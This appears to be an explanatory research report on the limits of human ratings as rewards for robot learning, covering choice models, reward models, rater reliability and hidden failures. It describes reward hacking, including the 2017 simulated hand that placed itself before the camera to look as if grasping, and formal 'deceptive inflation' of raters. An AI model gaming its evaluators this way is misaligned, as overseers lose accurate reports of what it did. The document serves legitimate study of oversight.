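# Limits of human evaluation as a reward signal for embodied task agents

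## How human ratings become a robot's reward

Engineers often use people's judgements of how well a task went to train robots or choose between them. For example, a person watches a robot fold a napkin and marks the attempt as a success or a failure, and a learning algorithm then changes the robot's behaviour so that it earns more success ratings. This works for tasks that nobody knows how to score with a formula. It also makes the robot's behaviour depend on what people notice, which attempts they watch, and how the learning system extends their judgements to attempts that nobody watched.

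The robots in this report are embodied agents, systems that carry out tasks through a physical or simulated body. Each agent has a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent senses into actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, with its recorded observations and actions.

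Most training starts with imitation. People steer the robot through the task by remote control, and the network learns to copy them. The resulting policy makes small mistakes, which put the robot in situations slightly unlike the demonstrations, where it makes bigger mistakes. According to *π*0.6* (2025), an article by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, demonstrations alone will easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but hardly ever one that succeeds every time. To improve further, the robot has to learn from its own attempts, good and bad. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, receives a number (the reward) for what happened, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. A person or some other source has to supply the reward, and the total over an episode is called the return.

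### Why physical tasks resist a written reward

Engineers have traditionally written a robot's reward by hand. For putting a bowl on a plate, an engineer might reward the robot for reducing the distance to the plate and add a success condition that the bowl is resting on the plate and the gripper is open. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 automatic evaluators for robots, and point out that the work of writing rewards grows with every task added to a general-purpose policy.

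Some tasks are hard to capture in a hand-written reward. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) note in *Position* that a robot folding a napkin may tear part of the cloth. If the reward only measures whether opposite corners meet, a robot that rips the hem still earns it in full. The engineer can add a penalty for tearing, but then the robot needs a way to detect tears from its cameras and joint sensors, and the next fault, such as a fold with the stain facing up, needs another penalty and another detector. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) raise the same problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* for cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple reward that roughly captures the goal tends to produce behaviour that earns the reward without satisfying anyone.

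A person who could not write a formula for a robot's reward can still look at the result of a task, such as a folded napkin, and judge it. This is the argument for using raters, who judge episodes in person or from video.

### Labels, scores and choices

A rating is any judgement a rater makes of an episode, and it usually takes one of three forms. A success label is a yes or a no. A numerical score allows for partial success. In *RoboArena* (2025), the robot evaluation network of Atreya and colleagues, evaluators score each attempt from 0 for failure to 100 for success. A choice between two episodes records only which one the rater thinks is better. *RoboArena* also collects choices, and its evaluators regularly give two policies the same score while clearly preferring one of them, for instance because it moved faster. Christiano and colleagues preferred choices because people found it much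 easier to compare episodes consistently than to score them consistently.

A label or a score is already a number. A choice is not, so turning it into a reward takes a model of how people choose. The standard one, which goes back to Bradley and Terry's work on paired comparisons in 1952, relates the probability of choosing episode A over episode B to their returns, G(A) and G(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B))))

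Suppose the napkin is neater in A, so that G(A) = 3 and G(B) = 2. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the rater picks A with probability 1/1.37, or about 0.73. With equal returns the probability is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is 0.95. So the model expects raters to make mistakes, mostly on close calls. (A fuller version multiplies the difference by a constant for how consistent the rater is. Here the units of G absorb it.)

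The formula depends only on the difference between the two returns, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 0.73. It can also be used in reverse to infer returns from choices. If raters pick A over B 73 times in 100, A's return is about 1 higher than B's. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the general result. If the rater sees everything and chooses as the formula describes, the full set of choice probabilities determines the return of every episode, up to a constant added to all of them, and this is enough to determine the best policy. Both conditions are strong. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not really choose this way, but they keep the model because it is optimistic, so any problem that arises under it should be at least as bad with real raters.

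### The training loop

Nobody can rate everything a learning robot does. Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so the usual arrangement puts a second network, the reward model, between the raters and the policy. It learns to predict ratings or task outcomes, and its output then serves as the reward. The whole process is a loop:

1. The current policy attempts the task and the system stores the episodes.
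2. Raters judge some of them.
3. A training algorithm fits the reward model to the ratings gathered so far.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
5. The changed policy produces new episodes, and the loop returns to the raters.

Fitting adjusts the network so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73 and the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and the next adjustment moves the predicted returns of the two episodes closer together.

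Christiano and colleagues brought this loop to deep reinforcement learning, using simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters compared clips one to two seconds long, and could also call two clips equally good or impossible to compare. The reward model predicted a reward for each moment of a clip, and the sum of these rewards replaced G in the formula. Their one change to the formula was to assume a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. Under the original formula, a rater almost never misjudges a lopsided comparison, but real people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the answer. With the change, the 0.73 above becomes 0.71, and the probability cannot exceed 0.95 no matter how large the gap in quality.

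Each of eight simulated robot tasks used 700 human comparisons of clips, which took between 35 minutes and an hour at three to five seconds per answer. The robots came close to what reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward, although training was less stable. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as error-free artificial ones. They were more useful on one task, a four-legged walker, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. In the best-known experiment, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which no one had a reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. People kept making comparisons throughout training because a reward model fitted only to early clips led to bizarre behaviour.

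### RECAP, a recent recipe

A good current example for physical robots is RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for improving a vision-language-action policy through practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) used it in *π*0.6* to train two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. People give the original demonstrations, may take over by remote control when the robot goes wrong, and label how episodes turned out.

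People judge each episode as a whole, and the robot judges only its individual movements, although the company's article describes it as judging for itself which of its behaviours were better. Amin and colleagues list the reliance on human labelling for reward among the system's limitations. For the success rates they report, annotators checked each attempt against task-specific criteria, such as the quality and placement of the fold or damage to the box, and the researchers combined the answers into a single yes or no.

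A simple rule turns a success label into a reward. Each step of an episode subtracts 1 point, and a failed ending subtracts a further large fixed penalty. A successful fold that takes 2,000 steps therefore has a return of −2,000, and one that takes 1,500 steps has a return of −1,500. Successful folds differ in return only by their speed, so neatness counts only to the extent that raters fail untidy work.

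One verdict at the end of a long task does not show which movements led to the outcome. A robot that grips the handled coffee filter of an espresso machine at a bad angle may not struggle until it tries to lock the filter into the machine. RECAP therefore trains a value function, a network that takes the current camera images and the instruction and predicts the return from that point to the end of the task. This network does the job of the reward model in the loop above. If it predicts 1,000 more steps to success, and 50 steps later it predicts 900, the robot has used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer, so those actions have an "advantage" of +50. If the prediction had instead risen to 1,100 steps, as it might after a bad grasp, the advantage would be −150.

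The system compares each advantage with a threshold and adds a line of text to the policy's input, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy never receives the number itself. Training uses all the data, including failures, so that the network learns which actions go with which text. At run time the text always reads "Advantage: positive". According to Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in the first version of *π*0.6*, the researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's latest attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded often but slowly, only 10 per cent did. A "positive" action is therefore better than most of what the robot has been doing, but it may still be poor.

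The system skips the calculation for human corrections and marks them all positive, even though Amin and colleagues concede that operators cannot guarantee the best possible movement.

The amounts of feedback are modest. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots collected 300 episodes in each of two rounds, without corrections, and the success rate passed 90 per cent after the first round. At one outcome label per episode, that makes about 600 labels, close to the 700 comparisons per task in 2017. The two figures are hardly comparable, however, because RECAP started from a policy trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, while the simulated robots started from scratch. On varied laundry and on espresso, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and cut failures by about half. In a stricter test, where a shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and facing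 up, two rounds of 600 episodes brought the success rate to 97 per cent.

Human ratings can also train a policy without being turned into a reward. Physical Intelligence's later model, described in *π0.7* (2026), trains on episodes that people have scored for quality from 1 to 5, marking the segments where the robot made a mistake. During training, the written prompt includes these scores and marks. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

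### Training, choosing, measuring

RECAP uses people's judgements to change the policy. Ratings, or a reward model's predictions of them, can also help select actions or training data. Tian and colleagues describe a robot whose policy stays fixed. The policy proposes several actions, a reward model scores the likely result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. Engineers can similarly keep the finished episodes that score well as training data.

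Human ratings are also used to measure how well robot policies perform. *RoboArena* spread this work over seven universities, where evaluators chose their own tasks and ran two anonymous policies one after the other in matched scenes. Their 612 comparisons ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at a single site, judged against a ranking built from the scores of 4,284 attempts. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a newer evaluation of the same type, can direct costly robot trials to the pairs of policies whose order is least certain.

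The same rating may be good enough for one of these purposes and not for another. Liang and colleagues observe that choosing needs only the order of the candidates, so a reward model that overrates them all by the same amount still picks the right one. The same error would make a success rate too high. Errors matter more in training, because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises the reward, including directions in which the reward is wrong. When people's judgements are used both to train and to measure, the evaluation can miss the same faults that training rewarded. If raters of cardboard boxes tend to miss a crushed corner, a policy that crushes corners will earn its reward and also do well in the evaluation.

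### Where errors enter

The rater misjudged what happened to that crushed corner. Raters can make this kind of mistake without being careless. Lang and colleagues mention that evaluators have misread the movement of a simulated robot hand, and a napkin torn on its underside looks perfect from above.

Even when raters judge every episode correctly, the sample of rated episodes can miss some of the robot's behavior. A kitchen robot that very occasionally drops a knife may go through several hundred rated episodes without dropping one, so the ratings will not reflect this fault.

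Finally, the reward model may generalize incorrectly from sound ratings to episodes that nobody rated. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spills some beside the plate, but two of the reward models they tested keep increasing the reward.

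## What a rating tells the learner

People can judge far more kinds of task than anyone can write checks for. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared ratings with programmed checks in a simulated 3D house, where an embodied agent carries out a person's instructions. One agent was trained on checks for six simple tasks, such as putting one object next to another, and another on a reward model fitted to human ratings. The agent trained on checks did well on the six tasks but poorly in 162 situations drawn from sessions in which people had tried to challenge an agent, where the agent trained on ratings did clearly better. In live sessions, people judged the agent trained on ratings successful 89 per cent of the time, a little over nine tenths of the rate for a human in the same role.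 The comparison was uneven because the ratings covered many more kinds of instruction than the checks did, but that breadth is the practical reason to use ratings.

There is also a mathematical argument that raters' comparisons contain everything a robot needs to find the best policy, if the raters behave as the choice formula describes.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Run backwards, the choice formula gives the gap between two returns. If P is the share of raters who pick episode A over episode B, then

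G(A) − G(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

A share of 73 in 100 again gives a gap of about 1, and 88 in 100 gives about 2. Comparing every possible episode with one reference episode therefore gives every return relative to the reference's. The reference's own return remains unknown, but it would add the same amount to every episode's return, so it cannot change which policy is best.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons of whole episodes determine the reward except in two respects. The reward for events that cannot happen could be anything, and "potential shaping" could have moved reward from one moment to another. Shaping assigns each situation a number Φ and adds Φ(next) − Φ(current) to the reward for every step. If holding the napkin has Φ = 5 and everything else has Φ = 0, the robot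 gets 5 extra points when it picks the napkin up and loses them when it lets go. The additions cancel over the episode, so the total stays the same (leaving aside any discount for later rewards). If raters also compare fragments of any length, including a single step against nothing, their choices determine the reward for every possible step.

This result depends on raters making mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that can be adapted to a robot. Suppose the robot can carry a glass slowly, which always works and is worth 0, or quickly, which breaks the glass half the time. A broken glass is worth −10. On average, rushing gains half a point if a quick success is worth 11 and loses half a point if it is worth 9. In both cases, a rater who never errs ranks quick success first, slow success second and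 a broken glass last. Only the error rate distinguishes the two cases, because people make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger. By the formula, raters would wrongly pick the slow success about 12 times in 100,000 if the gap is 9, and about 2 times in 100,000 if it is 11. No one will collect enough comparisons to see that difference directly. Episodes of intermediate quality would help, since the learner could then add up smaller gaps that raters misjudge more often.

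The proof rests on five premises, and a household robot strains all of them.

1. The rater sees everything that affects the return. A tear on the underside of a napkin violates this, and the guarantee fails with it.
2. Mistakes become rarer at exactly the rate in the formula. Suppose instead that raters pick the worse fold one time in ten, however large the gap. A neat fold then beats an average one 90 per cent of the time, an average one beats a crumpled one 90 per cent of the time, and the neat one also beats the crumpled one 90 per cent of the time. Each figure implies a gap of 2.2, although the first two gaps ought to add up to 4.4. The learner gets the order right and the distances wrong.
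3. One return lies behind all the choices. If half the raters care about speed and half about neatness, the fitted return may match nobody's view.
4. Raters compare every possible pair of episodes many times. Real projects collect hundreds or thousands of comparisons, mostly of things the robot already does.
5. The robot works in the setting where people rated it. Ratings of a robot that handles plastic plates put no limit on the reward for smashing a china one.

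Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are finite and that people rarely behave as the models assume. They treat their results as an upper bound on what a method can learn from its data.

### Careful rating with a few hundred comparisons

*RoboArena* is probably the best example of careful rating on physical robots. All seven sites use the same equipment: an arm with a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the scene. On request, a central server gives an evaluator two randomly chosen policies and conceals their names, so the trial is double-blind. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scores each attempt, chooses the better one by whatever criteria they like and writes down why. After each pair, evaluators also scored the other five policies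 in the study on the same task, so 612 comparisons produced 4,284 scored attempts.

The score measures the furthest progress the robot made, so it misses much of what happened before that point and everything after it. In one trial, both policies put a cup on the table and got the same score. One arm then returned to its starting pose while the other kept grabbing at the cup, and the evaluator preferred the policy that stopped. Another evaluator preferred a policy that moved decisively over one that solved the task by chance after several attempts. Atreya and colleagues found that the evaluator's preference did not match the scores in 11 per cent of comparisons, either because the scores were tied or because the other policy scored higher.

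A plain success label would hide even more. Tian and colleagues, who used these trials to test machine evaluators, note that the written reasons cover details such as grasp stability, placement quality, risky contact and shortcuts. In another example, their own robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid reached the table but hit the bowl on the way. A label that recorded only whether the object reached its target would count this as a success, and would do the same for a robot that poured most of the nuts onto the plate and the rest onto the table.

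How much a comparison reveals depends on the task's difficulty. Suppose policy A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and policy B 40 per cent. A alone will succeed in 36 per cent of paired trials and B alone in 16 per cent, so it soon becomes clear which policy is better. On an easy task, where they succeed 98 and 95 per cent of the time, both get the same result in 93 per cent of trials. Atreya and colleagues account for this in their ranking method, which estimates the difficulty of tasks from the choices alone. The method ranked the policies more accurately than the ordinary formula did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking of the seven policies.

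This is good evidence that raters can rank policies, but the reference ranking that *RoboArena* had to match came from the same evaluators' scores. The test would therefore not reveal a fault that evaluators consistently overlook. The network also uses only one type of robot, and *RoboColosseum* adds that the network's open-ended trials make it hard to vary a single factor.

### Marking the moment

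A score of 60 for setting a table does not show whether the robot lost points for a slow start, a misplaced fork or a dropped plate. Potential shaping formalizes this problem. Comparisons of whole episodes determine the total reward but not how it is distributed within the episode. This ambiguity doesn't change the best policy, so it would be harmless with unlimited data. But with a few hundred episodes, the learner gets only one yes or no for each episode of perhaps 2,000 movement steps and must work out which steps to repeat. RECAP handles this with a second network that predicts the return from each moment. Raters can also supply the missing detail.

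Abramson and colleagues asked raters to watch recorded sessions and click on the moments when the agent made progress towards its instruction or slipped back. When the instruction was to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, raters marked picking up the roll as positive and dropping it on the floor as negative. They left about 14 marks per session, or 5.1 million marks over 364,690 sessions. The researchers didn't ask raters to compare sessions because two five-minute sessions with different rooms, conversations and tasks have little in common, and even sessions that start identically soon diverge. Sessions with many physical robots are also hard to compare, because their surroundings are tedious to reset.

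The reward model assigns a utility, U, to the session so far. A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier one. The usual formula applies, with U in place of G. Training leaves out any pair of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The reward for each step is the change in U. For instance, U might be 0 at the start, 1 when the agent picks up the roll, 0.2 after it drops the roll and 2 when the roll is in the bathtub. The rewards are then 1, −0.8 and 1.8, which add up to 2. If U falls back each time the agent drops the roll, the agent gains nothing by dropping it and picking it up again.

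Training on this reward roughly doubled the agent's success at placing one object next to another, a task where further imitation no longer helped. The researchers checked this with a programmed test that was not used in training. They also ran the full loop twice on building towers, with 55,000 and then 66,000 new episodes, and the second agent scored higher than human players. Improvements were larger for movement than for answering questions.

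These results took roughly 30,000 hours of recorded sessions, which is practical in a simulated house but far beyond what most robot laboratories could collect. Marks also favour the short term. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent may avoid an action that raters often mark as a step backwards, even when it is the only way forward. A robot that has to empty a tidy shelf to reach the box behind it could have this problem. Every mark also counts equally, so dropping a plate counts no more against the agent than dropping a tissue roll.

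### Judging one quality at a time

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, keep whole-episode comparisons but have raters judge each quality separately. One of their robots moves toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another use the spatula but drop the toast. Raters have no good way to say which attempt is better overall. Instead, they write down the qualities they care about, such as hygiene, speed or damage to the toast, and choose the better attempt on each.

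A single reward model handles all the qualities. It takes the video together with the name of a quality, and the choice formula applies separately to each:

P(A preferred to B on hygiene) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A, hygiene) − G(B, hygiene))))

The policy then trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores included in its prompt. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies high scores. Torne and colleagues therefore don't have to decide how much speed to trade for hygiene, at least during training.

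Across four real tasks, the policies succeeded 75 per cent of the time on average. The next best method, which imitated the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts, reached 37 per cent. Policies trained on a single overall preference reached 34 per cent, even though their raters had answered about as many questions on three of the four tasks. On the toast task, the success rates were 70 per cent against 10. On the table-setting task, robots trained only on success labels learned where everything went but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down.

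The averages are impressive, but each method had only 20 attempts per task. The method's name also suggests that raters choose which qualities to judge, and they did so only for the toast, where they came up with 41 different labels over 295 pairs of attempts. For the other three tasks, the researchers drew up the list. The results therefore support splitting the judgement more strongly than they support letting raters choose how to split it. In a simulated sorting task, a single overall preference did almost as well as separate ratings (79 per cent against 84, within the margin of error). A different training method that averaged the separate scores reached only 18 per cent, so the outcome depends heavily on how the policy uses the ratings.

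Splitting the judgement into separate qualities may also help locate the important moments. In one table-setting episode, the predicted scores for the plates, cup and cutlery rose as the robot placed each one, although no rater had marked any moment. The score from the reward model trained on overall preferences jumped most near the end, when the robot was not completing anything important. This is a single example, but it suggests that asking a narrow question can partly make up for the lack of a time stamp. Having raters click on moments is still the better option when no two episodes are alike. When a laboratory can run the same task repeatedly, a few hundred comparisons on separate qualities take much less work than marking hundreds of thousands of sessions.

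### What a choice between two clips means

Short clips are another way to narrow down which moment mattered, and Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds. But a clip stops before the outcome is known, so the rater has to decide what to judge. The standard formula treats the choice as a verdict on the reward collected during the clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge "regret" instead, meaning how far the actions fell short of the best available. If V is the most reward the robot could still earn from a given situation, and luck plays no part, then

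regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

The two readings can lead to opposite preferences between two clips. Suppose the robot loses 5 points for breaking a glass and 1 for a small spill. In clip A, the robot swings a full glass towards a shelf, and the clip ends just before a collision it can no longer avoid. In clip B, the glass starts close to the shelf, and the robot swerves away, spilling a little, which is the best it could have done.

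| | Reward in the clip | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A, heading for the shelf | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Clip B, swerving away | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Clip A is ahead by 1 point on reward, so the formula predicts that raters will choose it 73 per cent of the time. If raters judge by regret instead, clip B is ahead by 5 points, and the formula predicts that they will choose it more than 99 per cent of the time. Knox and colleagues make the same point with an example of a car and a brick wall, and they suspect that most people would prefer the driver who escapes with a scrape.

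Their data also lean toward the regret reading. They collected 1,812 choices from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid, a simple game far from a robot task. The average penalty for predicting these choices, on the logarithmic measure used to train reward models, was 0.69 for coin flips, 0.62 for the reward reading and 0.57 for regret. This means the reward reading typically gave a probability of about 0.54 to the choice people made, and the regret reading about 0.57. Regret describes the choices better, but neither reading describes them very well, partly because people could also call two clips equal. The regret reading led to a near-optimal policy more often when there were few comparisons, but both readings did so when there were many. The *RoboArena* evaluator who marked a policy down for succeeding by chance was also judging the quality of the actions more than the result.

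Many projects collect people's choices and interpret them as judgments of total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if those people were judging regret instead. The learner would then recover how far each action falls short of the best one and treat that as the reward. This can still work in the original setting, because the best action scores 0 and everything else scores less. But which action is best depends on the robot's options, so the learned values may be wrong once someone moves a shelf or fits a better gripper. To judge regret, raters also need some idea of what the robot can do.

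Comparing clips of equal length also can't reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the napkin is folded. Adding 2 points to every step raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the comparisons come out the same, but the robot now earns 1 point per step for as long as it avoids finishing. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments. Skalse and colleagues avoid it in theory by allowing comparisons between fragments of different lengths, and many practical systems avoid it by making every episode the same length.

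Complete attempts avoid most of this trouble. If two attempts start from the same situation and run to the end, and chance plays no part, the reward and regret readings give identical probabilities. The matched pairs in *RoboArena* come fairly close to these conditions.

### How reliable raters are

The 11 per cent mismatch in *RoboArena* is between two ratings from the same person, and much of it is legitimate, since an evaluator can give equal scores and still have a preference. It does not measure how often two people would agree, because only one evaluator judges each pair. Abramson and colleagues likewise had an average of 1.2 raters per session. Using one rater per episode lets the same budget cover more episodes, but the learner then cannot distinguish a difficult case from a careless answer. If raters made independent mistakes 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three would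 be wrong about 3 per cent of the time, but it would triple the cost and would not catch a fault that all three overlook.

Published results also tend to come from selected raters. Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of the delivery game, with rewards expressed in dollars, and let them play it before asking them to make choices. They then discarded the answers of anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it. A household robot's owner would not be screened this way.

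Researchers often use simulated raters in place of people, which can make ratings look better than they are. Christiano and colleagues found this when they compared human answers with artificial ones. The possible reasons they gave for the weaker results from human feedback in their Atari experiments included labelling errors, inconsistency between people working on the same run, and an uneven rate of answering that concentrated labels on a few kinds of behaviour. A simulated rater also follows whichever formula the researchers programmed, so it cannot reveal that people follow a different one. In the delivery game used by Knox and colleagues, interpreting the first batch of human choices as comparisons of total reward produced a policy that did worse than moving at random. They had to collect a second batch, chosen specifically to help that interpretation.

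There is little evidence on rater fatigue. Torne and colleagues timed their raters and found that each answer took a little over half as long when people judged several qualities of the same pair, because they only had to watch the videos once. At that rate, giving five answers per pair, as on the toast task, still takes about 2.7 times as long as giving one. The timings do not show whether the hundredth answer was as careful as the first. Repeating a few early pairs at the end of a session would be an easy way to find out.

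## Behaviour the rater cannot see

Even a rested and careful rater can only judge what is visible. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's article on a project by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object using only people's choices between video clips. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be gripping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

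The robot could learn this behaviour without intending to fool anyone. From the single camera, a hand in front of the object looked much like a hand around it, so raters approved of both, and the reward model reproduced their error. Hovering in front of the object also takes far less skill than grasping it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) also blame the single viewpoint in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning.

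OpenAI's account consists of a few sentences and an animation. It gives no figures for how often the hand fooled people or how well it grasped after the lines were added, so the case is good evidence only that raters can be fooled this way.

### What a rater can miss

Camera angle is the easiest cause to fix. The information exists, and another camera or a few painted lines may be enough to show it to the rater.

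Other facts never reach a camera. A gripper can bruise a peach under the skin, overheat a motor, or press a plate hard enough to start a crack. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) measured how much detecting a failure depends on the type of sensor. Bedi simulated a two-armed robot that passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket, and kept only the episodes that the robot's own crude check had logged as successes, many of which had in fact failed. One automatic detector used the speeds of the arm joints to find these failures, and another used the object's position and size in the final camera image. For the cube, joint speeds alone revealed 97 per cent of the false successes, because a missing cube changes the load on the arm. For the peg, joint speeds revealed 65 per cent and the camera image revealed 94 per cent.

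The camera was the better sensor on both tasks, though only slightly for the cube, at 99 per cent. Bedi concludes that detecting such failures generally requires a camera or another sensor that observes the robot's surroundings, and warns that even the joint figures are too optimistic. They rest on speed differences of around one part in a thousand, which the noise in a real robot's sensors would hide. The study tested software, so it does not show how many of the badly seated pegs a person would have noticed.

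Some effects of a robot's actions appear only after the rating. If a robot loads a wooden chopping board into the dishwasher, a rater may approve because the board has not yet warped. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on chat assistants, distinguishes this problem from missing observations because it arises when people mispredict the consequences of an interaction. A better view of the dishwasher would not help the rater, who would need to inspect the board later or already know that dishwashers can warp wood.

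Finally, even when everything is on screen, raters may have too little time to take it in. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites experiments in which language models misled people who were short of time or expertise into overrating answers and computer programs. A rater who watches twenty minutes of kitchen cleaning at eight times normal speed could easily miss a dirty plate being put in the cupboard.

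### In the room or on video

A rater standing next to the robot can walk round the table, turn over a napkin, touch a pan and hear a gear grinding. *RoboArena*'s evaluators are in this position, since they arrange the objects and run the robot themselves. A rater watching a recording can pause, replay and put two attempts side by side, but has only what the camera recorded.

There is little evidence on how much this matters. In a 2006 pilot study, *Comparing human robot interaction scenarios using live and video based methods*, people judged a robot that fetched an object and approached them from different directions, once live and once on video. Their preferences and opinions agreed moderately to strongly across the two formats, although the researchers cautioned that video should not replace live trials. However, participants were judging how they liked the robot's approach, and there was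 never any doubt that it had hold of the object. Later comparisons of live and filmed robots have also tended to ask about impressions, such as how competent or unsettling the robot seems, so they do not show how many failed grasps a person in the room would catch that a video rater would miss.

Being in the room helps a rater only if they inspect the result. A rater who looks down at a folded napkin without turning it over sees only what a ceiling camera would.

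### What the rater believes happened

All these cases leave a gap between what happened and what the rater thinks happened. Lang and colleagues turn that gap into mathematics. Their rater sees an observation, such as a video, and forms a belief, which gives a probability to each episode that could have produced it. The rater then values the observation at the average return under this belief. For an episode A, the observed return is

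G_obs(A) = sum, over every possible episode E, of (probability the rater gives to E after seeing A) × G(E)

Suppose an intact folded napkin is worth 10 and a torn one 0. The rater sees a neat fold from above and is 90 per cent sure that the napkin is intact. The observed return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, whether or not the underside is torn. The rater therefore underestimates an intact napkin by 1 and overestimates a torn one by 9.

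The rater chooses between episodes by the usual formula, with G_obs in place of G. A learner that wrongly assumes the rater saw everything will therefore invert the formula and recover G_obs instead of G. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize the average observed return, J_obs, when it should maximize the average true return, J.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to a reference policy, normally the truly best one.

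A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if raters overestimate it more on average and it has a higher observed return. The 2017 hand fits this definition when the reference is a hand that really tries to grasp. The word "deceptive" refers only to the effect on the rater.

Overjustification is the opposite fault, in which a policy performs worse because it acts to make its good work visible. Raters underestimate its return less than they underestimate the reference policy's, but its true return is lower.

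A hypothetical robot packs ten items into a deep box whose sides hide them from the rater. Each correctly packed item is worth 1 point, and the rater gives each one a 70 per cent chance of being packed correctly. The robot could instead stop and hold each item up to the camera before lowering it slowly into view. This would remove all the rater's doubt, but the robot would lose 0.2 points per item for the extra time.

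| | True return | Observed return | Underestimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packs without stopping | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Shows every item | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Training on the rater's choices favours the robot that shows every item, so the owner gets slower packing. If the rater trusted hidden items 90 per cent of the time, the first robot would have an observed return of 9 and training would favour it instead. The break-even point is 80 per cent. Showing work is often good, and it would not be a fault here if the pauses did not slow the packing.

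Some scoring rules give no credit for success the rater cannot see. *Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies* (2026) instructs a machine evaluator to give the lowest score when no camera view shows evidence of the task, and not to infer success from hidden events. This is a sensible defence against fake grasps, but a policy trained on such scores would be rewarded for holding objects up to the camera.

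The central theorem concerns policies that have the highest possible observed return but not the highest true return. Such a policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any policy that has the highest true return but a lower observed return.

The proof takes only a few lines. For every episode, the overestimate minus the underestimate equals G_obs − G, since one of the two is always zero. Averaging over a policy's episodes gives

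average overestimate − average underestimate = J_obs − J

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must then be larger too, so overestimates have risen or underestimates have fallen. Deceptive inflation is a rise in overestimates together with a higher J_obs, and overjustification is a fall in underestimates together with a lower J. In the packing example, the right-hand side goes from −3 to 0, and the whole change comes from a fall in underestimates.

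*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A policy that is truly worse by some amount can be rated higher only if the raters' errors favour it by at least that amount. Showing every item lowers a policy's true score by 2 points but shifts the rater's error by 3 points in its favour.

The theorem needs several assumptions. The same episode must always produce the same observation, which rules out random camera noise. Raters make unlimited comparisons, follow the choice formula and work out an average over everything that might have happened. Their belief depends on what they see, not on which policy is running. Training then finds the policy that maximises the learned return. Lang and colleagues add that in a complicated setting, real people form beliefs about a few relevant features, not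 the whole course of events.

Even if every assumption held, the theorem would only classify the ways a policy can go wrong, without estimating how much performance is lost or how often. Lang and colleagues also construct cases in which raters overestimate the best policy, and others in which they underestimate a poor one. Finding that raters overestimate a robot therefore doesn't prove that training chose the wrong policy.

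### Why suspicion is not enough

A natural response is to tell raters to be more sceptical. A simplified version of the grasping case shows why this fails.

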